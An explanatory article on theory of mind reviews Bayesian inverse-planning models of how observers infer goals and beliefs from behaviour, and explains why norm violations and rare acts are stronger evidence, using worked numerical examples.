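# How observers infer goals and beliefs from behaviour, and what norm violations add

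## Behaviour, mental states and the two kinds of norm

People infer what others want, believe and intend from what they see them do. This capacity to explain and predict behaviour by attributing mental states is usually called theory of mind. How much an observer can infer from behaviour varies a good deal with the setting, and Uttich and Lombrozo (2010) give an example in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions*. When a speaker at a graduation ceremony wears a black academic gown, it would be odd to conclude that the speaker must love such gowns, because universities expect speakers to dress that way. If someone wears the same gown in a café, an observer has some grounds for inferring what is on the wearer's mind. Perhaps the wearer wants to look scholarly, or wrongly believes that today is graduation day.

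### Beliefs, desires, goals and intentions

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), psychologists who worked with chimpanzees. They called it a theory because nobody can observe a belief or a purpose directly, and because attributing one to someone can help predict what that person will do next. Other writers prefer "folk psychology", "mindreading" or "mentalizing". Bambini and Lecce (2025), in *At the heart of human communication*, find slight differences of focus among these terms ("folk psychology", for instance, is more concerned with lasting traits and personal histories), but all of them concern how people make sense of behaviour in terms of mental states.

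An agent is a person or animal that acts. A belief is anything the agent takes to be true, correctly or not. A desire is a favourable attitude to a state of affairs, which may be far outside the agent's control. A goal is a state of the world that the agent is acting to bring about. An intention is a decision to perform an action oneself.

Ordinary speakers distinguish desires from intentions fairly consistently. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, searched newspapers and magazines and found that "intend", "plan" and "decide" referred to the agent's own actions in 98% of cases, compared with 63% for "want", "wish" and "hope". When they asked students to fill gaps in sentences, 94% chose a verb of desire if the sentence was about someone else being back by midnight, and 82% chose a verb of intention if it was about the speaker being back by then. It also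 mattered where the attitude came in the agent's reasoning. When a large gift to charity was the conclusion Carl had drawn from his wish to seem generous, 97% chose an intention verb, compared with 43% when Carl still knew little about charities. Malle and Knobe's remaining criterion is commitment, since someone who intends to do something has settled on doing it.

On their account, people understand action as the last step in a process that starts with beliefs and desires. The agent reasons from these, considering whether an act is feasible and whether any stronger desire counts against it. Someone who wants to climb a mountain on Saturday may be unable to, or may prefer to do something else, in which case the desire remains but never becomes an intention. Otherwise, the agent forms an intention and acts on it, though an observer usually sees only the action.

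People agree on which actions are intentional. Chandrashekar, in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, repeated a 1997 study by Malle and Knobe twice, with 46 participants and then with 817, and found high agreement among raters whether or not they had received a definition of "intentional". This is evidence that people share a concept of intentionality, but not that the raters could correctly identify what a particular agent had in mind, which is much harder because the same movement is consistent with many mental states.

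*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) illustrates the difficulty with a woman who is walking down a street, suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have just posted a letter, an errand the observer knew nothing about, and be hurrying to her next goal. She may have a new goal because she changed her mind about where to go. She may have the same goal but a new belief, having realised that she was heading the wrong way. Or she may have no such reason and be taking an erratic route to the place she was always going to.

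An observer who knew either the woman's beliefs or her goal could make a good guess at the other. Usually the observer knows neither and has to estimate both together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) models how observers infer both of these and a third unknown, what the agent has been able to perceive, all at once.

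### Prescriptive and statistical norms

The gown example turns on what people expect in a given place, and the word "norm" covers two different sorts of expectation.

A prescriptive norm is a standard of what people ought to do in a situation. Some prescriptive norms are moral, such as the rule against harming others, and some are conventional, such as the rule about gowns at graduation. Heyes (2023) points out in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that a ban on needless harm may apply to everyone at all times, while a rule about who should wear a certain kind of hat clearly belongs to one group and one period. Norms don't have to be explicit. Hardly anyone could state how much eye contact is proper with a superior, but people notice when someone gets it wrong. Heyes uses "prescriptive" only for rules like the one against harm and treats conventional norms as a separate category. Uttich and Lombrozo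 count both as prescriptive, which is more useful here because both kinds of rule give a person a reason to comply.

A statistical norm is what most people do, whether or not anyone thinks they ought to. Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024), in *Human and nonhuman norms*, give the example of crowds drinking a lot of water on a hot day. Heat and thirst explain this pattern without any rule. Queuing at a bus stop is also a regularity, but social incentives help to maintain it, since people who conform gain acceptance and people who push in risk disapproval. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account Andrews and colleagues discuss, defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow provided they believe that most others follow it and that most others think they ought to.

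Most people queue and most think one should, so whoever pushes in breaks both a statistical and a prescriptive norm. But the two norms can conflict. In a town where nearly everyone drove the half-mile to the shops but thought people ought to walk, a resident who drove would break the prescriptive norm and follow the statistical one, while a resident who walked would do the reverse. Uttich and Lombrozo give the real example of organ donation. Americans generally think it is good to agree to donate one's organs after an accidental death, and agreeing requires little sacrifice, yet the actual donation rate is not very high. Uttich and Lombrozo suspect that such cases are uncommon, because people would mostly do what they think is right unless it required some sacrifice.

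A norm violation is behaviour that departs from either kind of norm. A prescriptive norm gives the agent a reason to act, while a statistical norm need not, though it does help an observer predict behaviour. Heyes cites evidence that, by the age of three to five, children can distinguish rules about what people should do from rules about what people do.

Hardly anyone wears an academic gown in a café, so doing so departs from the statistical norm. Whether it also breaks a prescriptive norm is debatable. Uttich and Lombrozo say only that the academic norm does not apply there, and a café has few rules about clothes. We cannot tell from this example alone whether the observer learns from the rarity of the behaviour or from its relation to a rule.

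### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, gives the amount by which an observation ought to change an observer's opinion. Let *h* be a hypothesis about the agent's mind and *a* the action observed. The prior, P(*h*), is how probable the hypothesis is before the observation. The likelihood, P(*a* | *h*), is how probable the action is if the hypothesis holds. The posterior, P(*h* | *a*), is how probable the hypothesis is afterwards, and the rule is

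P(*h* | *a*) = P(*a* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*a*)

The posterior probability of a hypothesis is its prior times its likelihood, divided by P(*a*), the overall probability of the action. To get P(*a*), the observer sums likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses under consideration, so the posteriors add up to one.

Suppose an observer is judging whether the person in the gown loves academic gowns, and that 1 person in 100 does (the numbers here are invented). At graduation every speaker wears a gown whether or not he loves them, so the likelihood is 1 on both hypotheses. The posterior probability that he loves gowns is (1 × 0.01) / (1 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99) = 0.01, the same as the prior, so the observer has learned nothing about whether he loves them. In the café, suppose a gown-lover wears one on 1 visit in 10 and anyone else on 1 visit in 10,000, perhaps on the way home from a ceremony. The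 posterior is then (0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.0001 × 0.99), or about 0.91.

The prior was the same in both places, so the difference comes from the likelihoods, which are equal at graduation and differ by a factor of a thousand in the café. From here on, "informative" behaviour means behaviour whose probability differs across hypotheses about the agent's mind.

The calculation also omits the possibility that the man thinks today is graduation day, because that hypothesis was not on the list. The observer has to supply both the hypotheses and the likelihoods, because Bayes' rule provides neither. Estimating the likelihoods requires some idea of how minds produce behaviour.

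### Where the study of the subject came from

Reisenzein and Rudolph's *The Discovery of Common-Sense Psychology* dates serious psychological research on that idea to 1958, when Fritz Heider published *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations*. Heider proposed that people deal with one another using a "naive psychology", much as they handle objects using a naive physics that they never put into words. Psychologists would have to study this naive psychology whether or not its principles were true, because it guides how people react. Heider had earlier theorised that we see an object, such as a stone, by inferring it as the cause of our sensations. He extended this theory to people, proposing that to perceive someone as an agent is to infer the beliefs, desires and sentiments that cause their behaviour.

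In the 1960s this became attribution theory, the study of how people assign causes to behaviour. In 1965 Edward Jones and Keith Davis published a theory of how observers infer lasting traits from acts, and Harold Kelley followed with an influential chapter in 1967. Reisenzein and Rudolph, drawing on the psychologist Bernard Weiner, think a collective volume of 1972 probably made attribution a dominant programme in social psychology. Its followers took up only part of Heider's work, mostly asking whether observers put an act down to the person or to the situation. Reisenzein and Rudolph report a criticism by Bertram Malle, who holds that Heider cared more about the difference between intentional action and other behaviour. Malle argues that, because social psychologists focused on a different distinction, they long neglected the most ordinary explanation of an action, the agent's reasons for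 it.

Premack and Woodruff came to those reasons from animal research. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short videotapes of a man struggling with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of his reach, and then offered her two photographs, one showing a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the same problem, in which the man had to lift cement blocks out of a box. Premack and Woodruff favoured the interpretation that Sarah attributed to the man a purpose and some knowledge of how to achieve it. They granted that this first experiment could not rule out two other explanations, that Sarah was completing a familiar sequence or that she was choosing what she would have done in his place.

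Thirty years later Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed the evidence and concluded that chimpanzees understand the goals, intentions, perceptions and knowledge of others, but that no experiment had yet shown that they understand false beliefs. In 2024 Andrews and colleagues still described belief attribution by apes as controversial. False beliefs also became the standard test for children. In one version, a child must work out what a character expects to find in a candy box that holds pencils. A child who considers only what is in the box will answer incorrectly.

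The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the reasoning itself. One can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up, as a cook does who knows what happens to a pot left on the burner, or from its design, as anyone does who expects an alarm clock to ring at the hour it is set for. The third way, which Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls the intentional stance, has four steps:

1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
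2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out in the same way what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

The "ought" here is a norm of rationality, not of morals or custom. By default, the observer assumes the agent has true beliefs about whatever it has been exposed to and familiar desires, such as those for food, comfort and survival. Attributing a false belief or a bizarre desire needs a special explanation. Dennett describes a man who phoned a biologist from a bar to settle a bet on whether rabbits are birds, and swore when told they are not. He may really have believed that rabbits are birds, but most people would want to know how he came to believe it.

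### Two accounts of the inference

Dennett's steps go from beliefs and goals to a prediction of behaviour, whereas the observer in the café has to infer beliefs and goals from behaviour. There are two main accounts of how people do this.

Uttich and Lombrozo hold that observers start from the norms that apply to a situation. A prescriptive norm already gives people a reason to comply, so observers learn little about a person's mental states from compliance. They learn more from a violation, because the person must have had a stronger reason to break the norm. Uttich and Lombrozo call this the rational scientist view.

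The other begins with rational choice. In what Baker and colleagues (2009) call inverse planning, the observer assumes that an agent plans more or less rationally and asks which goals and beliefs would have led it to act as it did. Inverse planning can work without norms. The agents in their experiments move through simple mazes, where only the walls, the distances and the places an agent might want to reach matter.

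Each account can supply the likelihoods used in Bayes' rule. To explain why the resident drives half a mile to the shops, an observer using the first account would look for whatever outweighed the duty to walk, while an observer using the second would look for the errand, the hurry or the belief about the weather that made driving the best choice.

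## How inverse planning works back from an action to a goal

A student comes out of his office to buy lunch. One food truck stands close by and another on the far side of campus, and he walks to the far one. Anyone watching would guess that he prefers the food there, since he could have saved himself the walk. Inverse planning reaches the same guess by a calculation in four steps:

1. List the goals the agent might have and the beliefs it might hold, and give each combination a prior probability.
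2. For each combination, work out how likely a roughly rational agent would be to take each of the actions open to it.
3. See which action the agent takes, and pick out its probability under each combination.
4. Multiply that probability by the combination's prior, and rescale the results so that they add up to one.

In symbols,

P(goal, belief | action) ∝ P(action | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

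where ∝ means "is proportional to". This is Bayes' rule again, with the rescaling in place of the division by P(*a*). The likelihoods come from step 2, which needs a model of how people choose.

### From utilities to probabilities

The utility of an action, U(*a*), is the reward the agent expects from it minus what it costs. An agent that never slipped would always take the action with the highest utility. People do slip, and they also have reasons that an observer knows nothing about, so most versions of inverse planning use the softmax choice rule:

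P(*a*) ∝ exp(β U(*a*))

Here exp(*x*) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The observer calculates exp(βU) for every available action and divides each result by their total. Beta (β) measures how reliably the agent picks the best option. At a beta of 0 the agent chooses at random, and at a very high beta it almost always picks the best one. With two options and a beta of 1, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time if its utility is one unit higher, and 99.3% if it is five units higher.

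Suppose, using invented numbers, that reaching the near truck lowers the student's utility by 1 and reaching the far truck lowers it by 3. His favourite food adds 4 and the other food adds 1. Beta is 1, and each truck is equally likely to sell his favourite. The student and the observer both know which truck is where, and the observer wants to find out which food the student prefers.

If his favourite is at the far truck, going there has a utility of 4 − 3 = 1 and going to the near one has a utility of 1 − 1 = 0. The far truck's utility is higher by 1, so he goes there with probability 0.73. If his favourite is at the near truck, going there has a utility of 4 − 1 = 3 and going to the far one has a utility of 1 − 3 = −2. The near truck's utility is higher by 5, so he goes to the far one with probability 0.007.

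The priors are equal, so they cancel. When he walks to the far truck, the probability that it sells his favourite rises from 0.50 to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.007), or 0.99. When he stops at the near truck, the probability that it sells his favourite rises only to 0.993 / (0.993 + 0.27), or 0.79. The long walk is stronger evidence because someone who preferred the near food would hardly ever take it, while someone who preferred the far food would stop at the near truck about a quarter of the time to avoid the walk.

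The difference between 0.99 and 0.79 comes entirely from the costs. If both trucks cost 1 to reach, either choice would raise the probability to 0.95. An observer who thought the student more erratic, and so used a beta of 0.5, would reach only 0.89 after the long walk and 0.71 after the short one.

### Inferring a belief along with a goal

Now suppose that a building hides the far parking spot and the far truck does not come every day. The observer no longer knows whether the student believes the truck is there. If the student walks there and finds nothing, he loses 3 for the walk and gets no lunch. Two possible favourites and two possible beliefs make four combinations, each with a prior of 0.25.

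| His favourite food is at | He believes the far truck is | Probability that he walks to the far spot | Posterior after he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| the far truck | there | 0.731 | 0.928 |
| the far truck | not there | 0.047 | 0.060 |
| the near truck | there | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| the near truck | not there | 0.002 | 0.003 |

After seeing the walk, the observer adds up the rows and raises the probability that the student prefers the far truck's food from 0.50 to 0.99, and the probability that he believes the truck is there from 0.50 to 0.94. The observer can infer both the desire and the belief from one action because the walk is worthwhile only if the student has both. The inference also holds if the observer can see that the far spot is empty, in which case the inferred belief is false.

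### Plans with many steps

Most actions belong to a longer sequence, and their value depends on what they make possible later. The standard way to describe choices of this kind is a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, the effects of each action (which may be uncertain), and the rewards and costs. In 2009 Baker and colleagues illustrated it with golf. The state is the current hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot. Difficult shots have less certain results than easy ones, and every shot has a cost of 1.

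A plan for a Markov decision process gives the best action in every state, taking all future costs into account. The observer puts the long-run value of each action into the softmax rule in place of the one-step utilities above.

Unlike the golfer, who can see where the ball is, the student cannot see behind the building. Researchers model problems like this with a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be, revises these probabilities when it sees something new, and uses them to plan. It may go somewhere just to look, if what it finds out could lead to a better choice of lunch.

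### Mazes

The first test by Baker and colleagues used the simpler, fully observable kind of problem. Sixteen people watched films of a dot moving through a maze of 17 by 9 squares. The maze had three marked goals, A, B and C, and a wall, which in some films had a gap. The researchers told the viewers that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. Each of the 99 films stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was.

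The gap changed what people inferred from the same movement. When an alien went round a solid wall, its path fitted A and B about equally well. When it went round a wall with a gap, viewers thought B much less likely, because an alien heading for B would have taken the short cut. So viewers were considering a path the alien could have taken but did not.

The researchers compared four models. In the first, the alien has a single fixed goal. In the second, its goal can change along the way. In the third, it may have a subgoal, a place it wants to visit before its final goal. The fourth is a rule of thumb that needs no planning, under which the alien probably wants whatever it has just moved towards.

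A second experiment, with 16 people, asked about an alien's goal at an earlier point on a path that the viewers had already seen to its end. In a third, 23 people watched an alien make up to four journeys and then predicted its route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's average ratings. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is none. The researchers fitted the models to some of the films and tested them on the others.)

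| Model | Goal so far | Goal at an earlier point | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Most recent movement | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the rule of thumb did almost as well as the best planning model, because an alien on a direct path is nearly always moving towards its goal. It failed on a small set of films in which the latest steps fitted goals A and B equally well but the earlier steps favoured one of them. When the alien had gone round a wall with a gap in it, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, whereas the rule of thumb predicted about equal ratings.

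No planning model did best in all three comparisons. The model with changing goals was best at explaining a path, and the model with subgoals was best at predicting a new one. A flexible enough list of goals can explain any path, since one could put a subgoal at every bend. Bayes' rule counters this if complicated goals have lower priors, because a subgoal is then favoured only if it makes the path much more probable. People's predictions followed this pattern. They inferred a subgoal when an alien made a large detour, and did so more confidently when it passed through the same spot from several starting points. Similarly, someone who always goes past the same shop on the way home, wherever he sets out from, probably means to go there.

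The experiments are good evidence that people consider an agent's whole path and the alternatives to it. They are weaker evidence about where the list of possible goals comes from, because the researchers supplied the list and chose different versions of it as the best account of different tasks.

### Food trucks

The aliens in the mazes knew where everything was, but the agent in the 2017 experiments by Baker and colleagues did not, so observers had to infer its beliefs as well as its goal.

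In one animation, a student can see a Korean food truck from his office. He walks past it and round a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, then turns back and eats at the Korean one. Viewers concluded that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. A rule such as "people want what they move towards" could not produce that answer, because the goal they inferred never appears in the scene.

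The model behind this work splits the likelihood into three parts:

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percepts, old belief) × P(percepts | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

A percept is something the agent sees. Reading from right to left, the observer starts with priors, then works out what the agent could see from where it stood, how seeing that would change its beliefs, and what it would do given those beliefs and its desires. The observer can reason through this chain in either direction. If the student goes behind the building and never comes back, an observer who cannot see the far spot can infer that a truck is there and that the student prefers it to the Korean truck.

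Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and his original belief in 73 scenarios. In a second experiment, 176 people saw only the path and had to infer where three food carts were. They knew the agent liked cart A best, then B, then C, and that A and B might be closed. In one case, the agent saw the cart at the north spot, went to look at the west spot, and came back to eat at the north one. The north cart could not be A, because he would have stayed there if it was open and not come back if it was closed. It could not be C either, because he would have settled for C only after finding the other two closed, and he never looked at the east spot. So it was B, and he must have found A closed at the west spot, or he would have gone on looking for it. Participants overwhelmingly chose that arrangement.

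Baker and colleagues compared the full model with two versions that each lacked one part, and with a formula that predicted the ratings directly from the agent's movements.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent's beliefs are always true | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

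Leaving out the effort of walking weakened the model's predictions about desires and ruined those about beliefs. If walking takes no effort, a trip round the building doesn't suggest that the student expected to find anything there. Likewise, a model that doesn't allow for false beliefs gets his desires wrong, because it can't explain well why he would make the trip and then return to the first truck.

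The movement cues predicted beliefs about as well as the full model did, but only with ten weights fitted to people's answers, and their predictions fell mostly into two clusters. The 73 scenarios came in seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" and "looks behind the building and returns", and the full model's high correlation for desires came from telling these types apart. Within a type, its finer predictions had no detectable relation to people's ratings of desires and a modest relation to their ratings of beliefs.

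The theory is about which conclusions follow from which evidence, and people could reach those conclusions by several mental procedures. The computer program runs through every combination of belief and desire, but Baker and colleagues do not suppose that people do. An observer might guess the student's desires first and use them to work out his beliefs.

### Choices among known options

Often an observer sees only a choice, not a path. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who orders a boxed lunch containing an aubergine sandwich. If hers was the only box with aubergine, she probably likes aubergine. If it was also the only box with a cookie, she may have wanted the cookie.

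Their model adds up the utilities of the items in each option, applies the softmax rule, and inverts it using Bayes' rule. To test it, they gave 85 students 47 cards, each showing someone's choice between bags of sweets. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for one particular sweet, X. Choosing a bag with only X in it over a bag of four other sweets ranked highest. Choosing X along with three other sweets over a single sweet ranked much lower, since almost anyone would do that. The model's order and the students' average order had a rank correlation of 0.98, without any fitting to the students' answers. About half of the students saw electric shocks instead of sweets and judged how well someone tolerated shock X. For them, the correlation was 0.90.

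Jern and colleagues also tested parts of Bayes' rule separately. One partial model used only the probability of the choice if X were the person's favourite. For sweets, its correlation with the students' order was −0.51. It ranked choices with no alternative highly, because a person with only one bag to choose from is certain to take it, whatever he likes. Another model used only how surprising the choice was overall, and its correlation was 0.74. It went wrong on choices such as one bag out of four that all contained X, where picking any particular bag is fairly improbable but reveals nothing about the person's preference for X.

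Social psychologists had long used rules of thumb for such cases. One, from Jones and Davis's 1965 theory, is that a choice reveals more if the chosen option has something the others lack. In 1974 Newtson drew two rules from this: we can be surer that someone wanted X if fewer other things came with it, and if the person gave up more to get it. These rules can conflict. Suppose Lee takes a bag containing X and another sweet, giving up two bags of two sweets each, while Rachel takes a bag containing only X, giving up two bags of one sweet each. The first rule makes us surer that Rachel wanted X, because nothing else came with it, but the second makes us surer about Lee, who gave up more sweets.

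Newtson found that people see a stronger preference in Rachel's kind of choice, but he could not explain why with his rules. On the inverse model, even if Lee loved X, he might well have picked another bag that held two sweets he fairly liked. If Rachel loved X, no other bag would have appealed to her more. Jern and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20 people, who again tended to see the stronger preference in Rachel's choice.

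In a further experiment, 30 participants thought that repeated choices were stronger evidence of a preference than a single choice. This is consistent with the softmax rule, which treats choices as partly unpredictable. If people always took the best option, seeing someone make the same choice several times would be no more informative than seeing it once.

The evidence against rules of thumb is weaker for shocks than for sweets. For 21 of the 39 participants whose shock rankings the researchers analysed, a formula with a single cue, such as the number of shocks chosen, fitted better than the inverse model. The best cue differed from person to person, and the researchers picked it after seeing the answers. Still, some people may well have used a rule of thumb when the task was unpleasant or hard to think about.

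### The naive utility calculus

In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2016) named the assumption that these models share. Jern and colleagues define the naive utility calculus as people's expectation that others will generally make the choices that bring them greater utility. "Naive" has the same meaning here as in Heider's naive psychology.

The calculus explains why knowing how much effort an action takes is so useful to an observer. The student who walked to the far truck spent 3 units of effort when he could have spent 1. If he never made mistakes, the food there must have been worth at least 2 units more to him than the food nearby. If he had gone to the near truck, we would know only that the far food was not worth 2 units more to him, and he might still have preferred it. The softmax rule makes these limits less exact but doesn't change their direction.

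Some of this expectation appears in infancy. In experiments that György Gergely and Gergely Csibra began in the 1990s, infants watched a shape repeatedly jump over an obstacle to reach an object, until the infants lost interest. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. Infants generally look longer at what they do not expect, and they looked longer when the shape still jumped than when it went straight to the object.

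In *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, Liu and Spelke (2017) identified several simpler explanations for this. The infants might have had a rule that things go straight to their goals when nothing is in the way. They might have learned during the experiment that this shape moved efficiently, or that its jumps were just high enough to clear the obstacle. So Liu and Spelke kept a barrier in place throughout. Twenty infants aged six months watched a red ball with a face jump over tall barriers of various heights. Then a very low barrier came down, and the ball cleared it with either a low jump or one as high as its highest earlier jump. Neither path was straight, and the high jump was the familiar one. The infants looked at the high jump for 16.2 seconds on average, compared with 11.4 seconds for the low jump.

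This result could mean only that infants like watching high, fast jumps, so a control experiment had the ball make the same jumps with no barrier in its way. In another experiment, the ball began by jumping for no reason. Infants still expected it to take the more efficient path once there was a barrier, which they could not have learned from its earlier behaviour. From the three experiments, with 60 infants, Liu and Spelke concluded that six-month-olds expect agents to act efficiently, not merely to move in straight lines.

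This does not show that infants attribute beliefs or desires. Gergely and Csibra thought that infants might reason using only the surroundings, the goal and the action. An infant who expects agents to act efficiently can work out any one of these from the other two, without considering the agent's mental states. The maze model of 2009 has the same three parts. An observer needs to consider the agent's beliefs only when the agent may be wrong or uncertain about the world, as the student was.

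### Learning what someone values

In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) applied inverse planning to how much people care about others. Participants played dictator games, in which one player chooses between two ways of paying both players and the other has no say. In some rounds participants made the choice themselves, and in others they predicted another player's choice.

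The utility function in the Utility Bayesian Model has separate weights for the chooser's own payoff, the other player's payoff, being behind the other player and being ahead. Suppose someone chooses 4 for each player over 5 for himself and 1 for the other. He may want the other player to do well, or he may dislike being ahead. An observer can't distinguish these motives from a single choice, so the payoffs varied at random from round to round. After each choice, the observer in the model gives more probability to the combinations of weights that made the choice likely, and the posterior from one round becomes the prior for the next.

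This model predicted participants' guesses better than models without Bayesian updating. It also outperformed over 15,000 models in which observers sort people into types, such as selfish or fair. People seem to place one another on a continuous scale.

Stanley and colleagues had the same people both choose and predict, so they could compare what people expect of others with how others behave. When choosing, people gave their own payoff about nine times the weight of a stranger's, and when predicting, they correctly expected self-interest to dominate. But they disliked being ahead more than being behind, and expected others to dislike being behind more. An observer who updates sensibly can therefore still start from a mistaken prior, which only further observations will correct.

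### Adding physical forces

In the models so far, an agent that decides to move always succeeds, whereas real people have to push and carry things and sometimes get stuck. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model called SIMPLE that combines inverse planning with a physics engine, a program that computes how bodies move and collide. SIMPLE simulates how two agents would move under each hypothesis about their goals, their strength and their attitude to each other. The closer the simulated movements are to the observed ones, the more probable the hypothesis.

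SIMPLE was tested on 100 animations of two shapes moving around a room with walls, objects and four corners to aim for. The 200 human viewers identified the shapes' goals correctly 78% of the time, and their relation (friendly, neutral or hostile) 89% of the time. SIMPLE's probabilities correlated with the viewers' answers at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relations. The correlations for the other models were all below 0.6. These models included a version of inverse planning without physics and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model released in 2025.

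The version without physics did well at recognising that two shapes were ignoring each other, since they were heading for different things, but it identified only 35% of those shapes' goals because it did not consider whether a shape was strong enough to move the object it was pushing. SIMPLE had trouble when two shapes wanted the same object. It identified 59% of their goals, compared with 76% for people, and often concluded that one shape was trying to thwart the other when it only wanted the object for itself. SIMPLE also needs many simulations for each judgment, whereas people judge quickly and without apparent effort.

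### What the standard model takes as given

These calculations depend on the observer having the right list of options. Jern and colleagues' participants could see every bag, but someone who watches the student cross campus may not know that the near truck has closed. The student would then have to go to the far one whatever he liked, so the walk would be no evidence of his taste, but the observer would still put the probability at 0.99. The softmax rule also counts equivalent options separately. Jern and colleagues mention a commuter who drives when he could take a red bus. If a blue bus starts running on the same route and he still drives, the model treats this as stronger evidence that he likes driving, even though the blue bus offers him nothing the red one didn't.

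The observer also has to know the cost of each action. In their maze studies, Baker and colleagues gave each step in their models a cost proportional to its length, and assumed that participants would do the same without being told to. That assumption is reasonable for distance, but it is harder to know how burdensome a particular person finds making a phone call or apologising.

Inverse planning also assumes that people choose near-rationally. The softmax rule allows for random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman point out that people plan badly and make choices that are inconsistent over time. The researchers in the food-truck experiment excluded such behaviour by analysing only the 73 scenarios that a rational agent could have produced and dropping five others. They suggest that people may expect too much rationality of one another outside simple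 settings like finding lunch, where most of us do plan well.

Finally, the standard model does not include norms. Stanley and colleagues deliberately set social norms aside, along with reputation and reciprocity, even in their study of how people treat one another. Suppose the student walks round the edge of a lawn because a sign tells people to keep off it. An observer who considered only distances would see a needless detour and would have to conclude that he was being careless or had some errand along the way.

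## Why uncommon behaviour is stronger evidence

Behaviour can be unusual without breaking any rule. Suppose one in eight customers at a café takes cream in their coffee and the rest drink it black. Nobody thinks people ought to do either, so the only norm is a statistical one. An observer still learns much more about a customer's tastes when the customer takes cream than when they drink it black, and Bayes' rule determines how much more.

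### The balance between two acts

Let *h* be the hypothesis that a customer strongly likes cream, *a* the act of taking cream and *b* the act of drinking coffee black. The customer does one or the other. The probability that the customer likes cream is therefore the probability of liking it and taking it, plus the probability of liking it and drinking black coffee anyway:

P(*h*) = P(*a*) × P(*h* | *a*) + P(*b*) × P(*h* | *b*)

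So the prior is an average of the two posteriors the observer might reach, weighted by how often each act occurs. Since P(*a*) and P(*b*) add up to one, the left side can also be written as P(*a*) × P(*h*) + P(*b*) × P(*h*). Collecting the terms for each act gives

P(*a*) × [P(*h* | *a*) − P(*h*)] = P(*b*) × [P(*h*) − P(*h* | *b*)]

When a customer will do one of two things, the two acts shift the observer's belief in opposite directions, and each shift multiplied by the probability of its act gives the same amount. If the probability of ordering cream is 1/8 and that of ordering black coffee is 7/8, cream must move the belief seven times as far as black coffee does. Otherwise, the observer could expect to be more confident on average after the order than before it, and so ought to be more confident already.

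To put numbers on the shifts, suppose that one person in ten strongly likes cream, that these people take it 80% of the time, and that everyone else takes it 5% of the time (all invented figures). Among 1,000 customers we would then expect:

| | Take cream | Drink it black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly like cream | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

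Of the 125 people who take cream, 80 strongly like it, so seeing someone take cream raises the probability that they strongly like it from 0.10 to 0.64. Of the 875 who drink black coffee, 20 strongly like cream, so seeing someone drink black coffee lowers that probability from 0.10 to 0.023. The first change is 0.54 and the second is 0.077, a seventh as large.

A common act can only weakly confirm any hypothesis. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by P(*a* | *h*) / P(*a*), and since P(*a* | *h*) is at most 1, the multiplier is at most 1 / P(*a*). If one customer in eight takes cream and the rest drink their coffee black, taking cream could make a hypothesis up to eight times as probable as before. Drinking black coffee could raise the probability of any hypothesis about the customer's taste, diet or mood by at most a seventh. Similar reasoning may help explain why a bad act often affects people's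 impressions of someone more than a good one does, if most people behave decently most of the time.

A common act can, however, be strong evidence against something. Suppose that people who strongly like cream take it 99% of the time instead of 80%. People without that strong liking are then 95 times as likely to drink their coffee black as people with it, while people with it are only about 20 times as likely to take cream. By this ratio, black coffee is the stronger evidence. It still changes the observer's belief less, because the observer already thought a strong liking improbable. Black coffee lowers the probability of a strong liking from 0.10 to 0.001, while cream raises it from 0.10 to 0.69.

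### When a rare act tells the observer nothing

The amount on each side of the balance can be worked out from the prior and the two likelihoods. Writing "not *h*" for the hypothesis that the customer has no strong liking for cream, it is

P(*h*) × P(not *h*) × [P(*a* | *h*) − P(*a* | not *h*)]

In the café, this is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.80 − 0.05), or 0.0675. Both 0.125 × 0.54 and 0.875 × 0.077 give the same value. The difference in brackets must come from the customer's mind affecting their behaviour. If there is no difference, both products are zero, however rare the act.

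An uncommon act is evidence about a mental state only if the probability of the act depends on that state. Suppose that one customer in 200 sneezes at the counter, and that people who strongly like cream sneeze as often as people who don't. After a sneeze, the probability that the customer strongly likes cream is still 0.10, though the sneeze may be good evidence of a cold.

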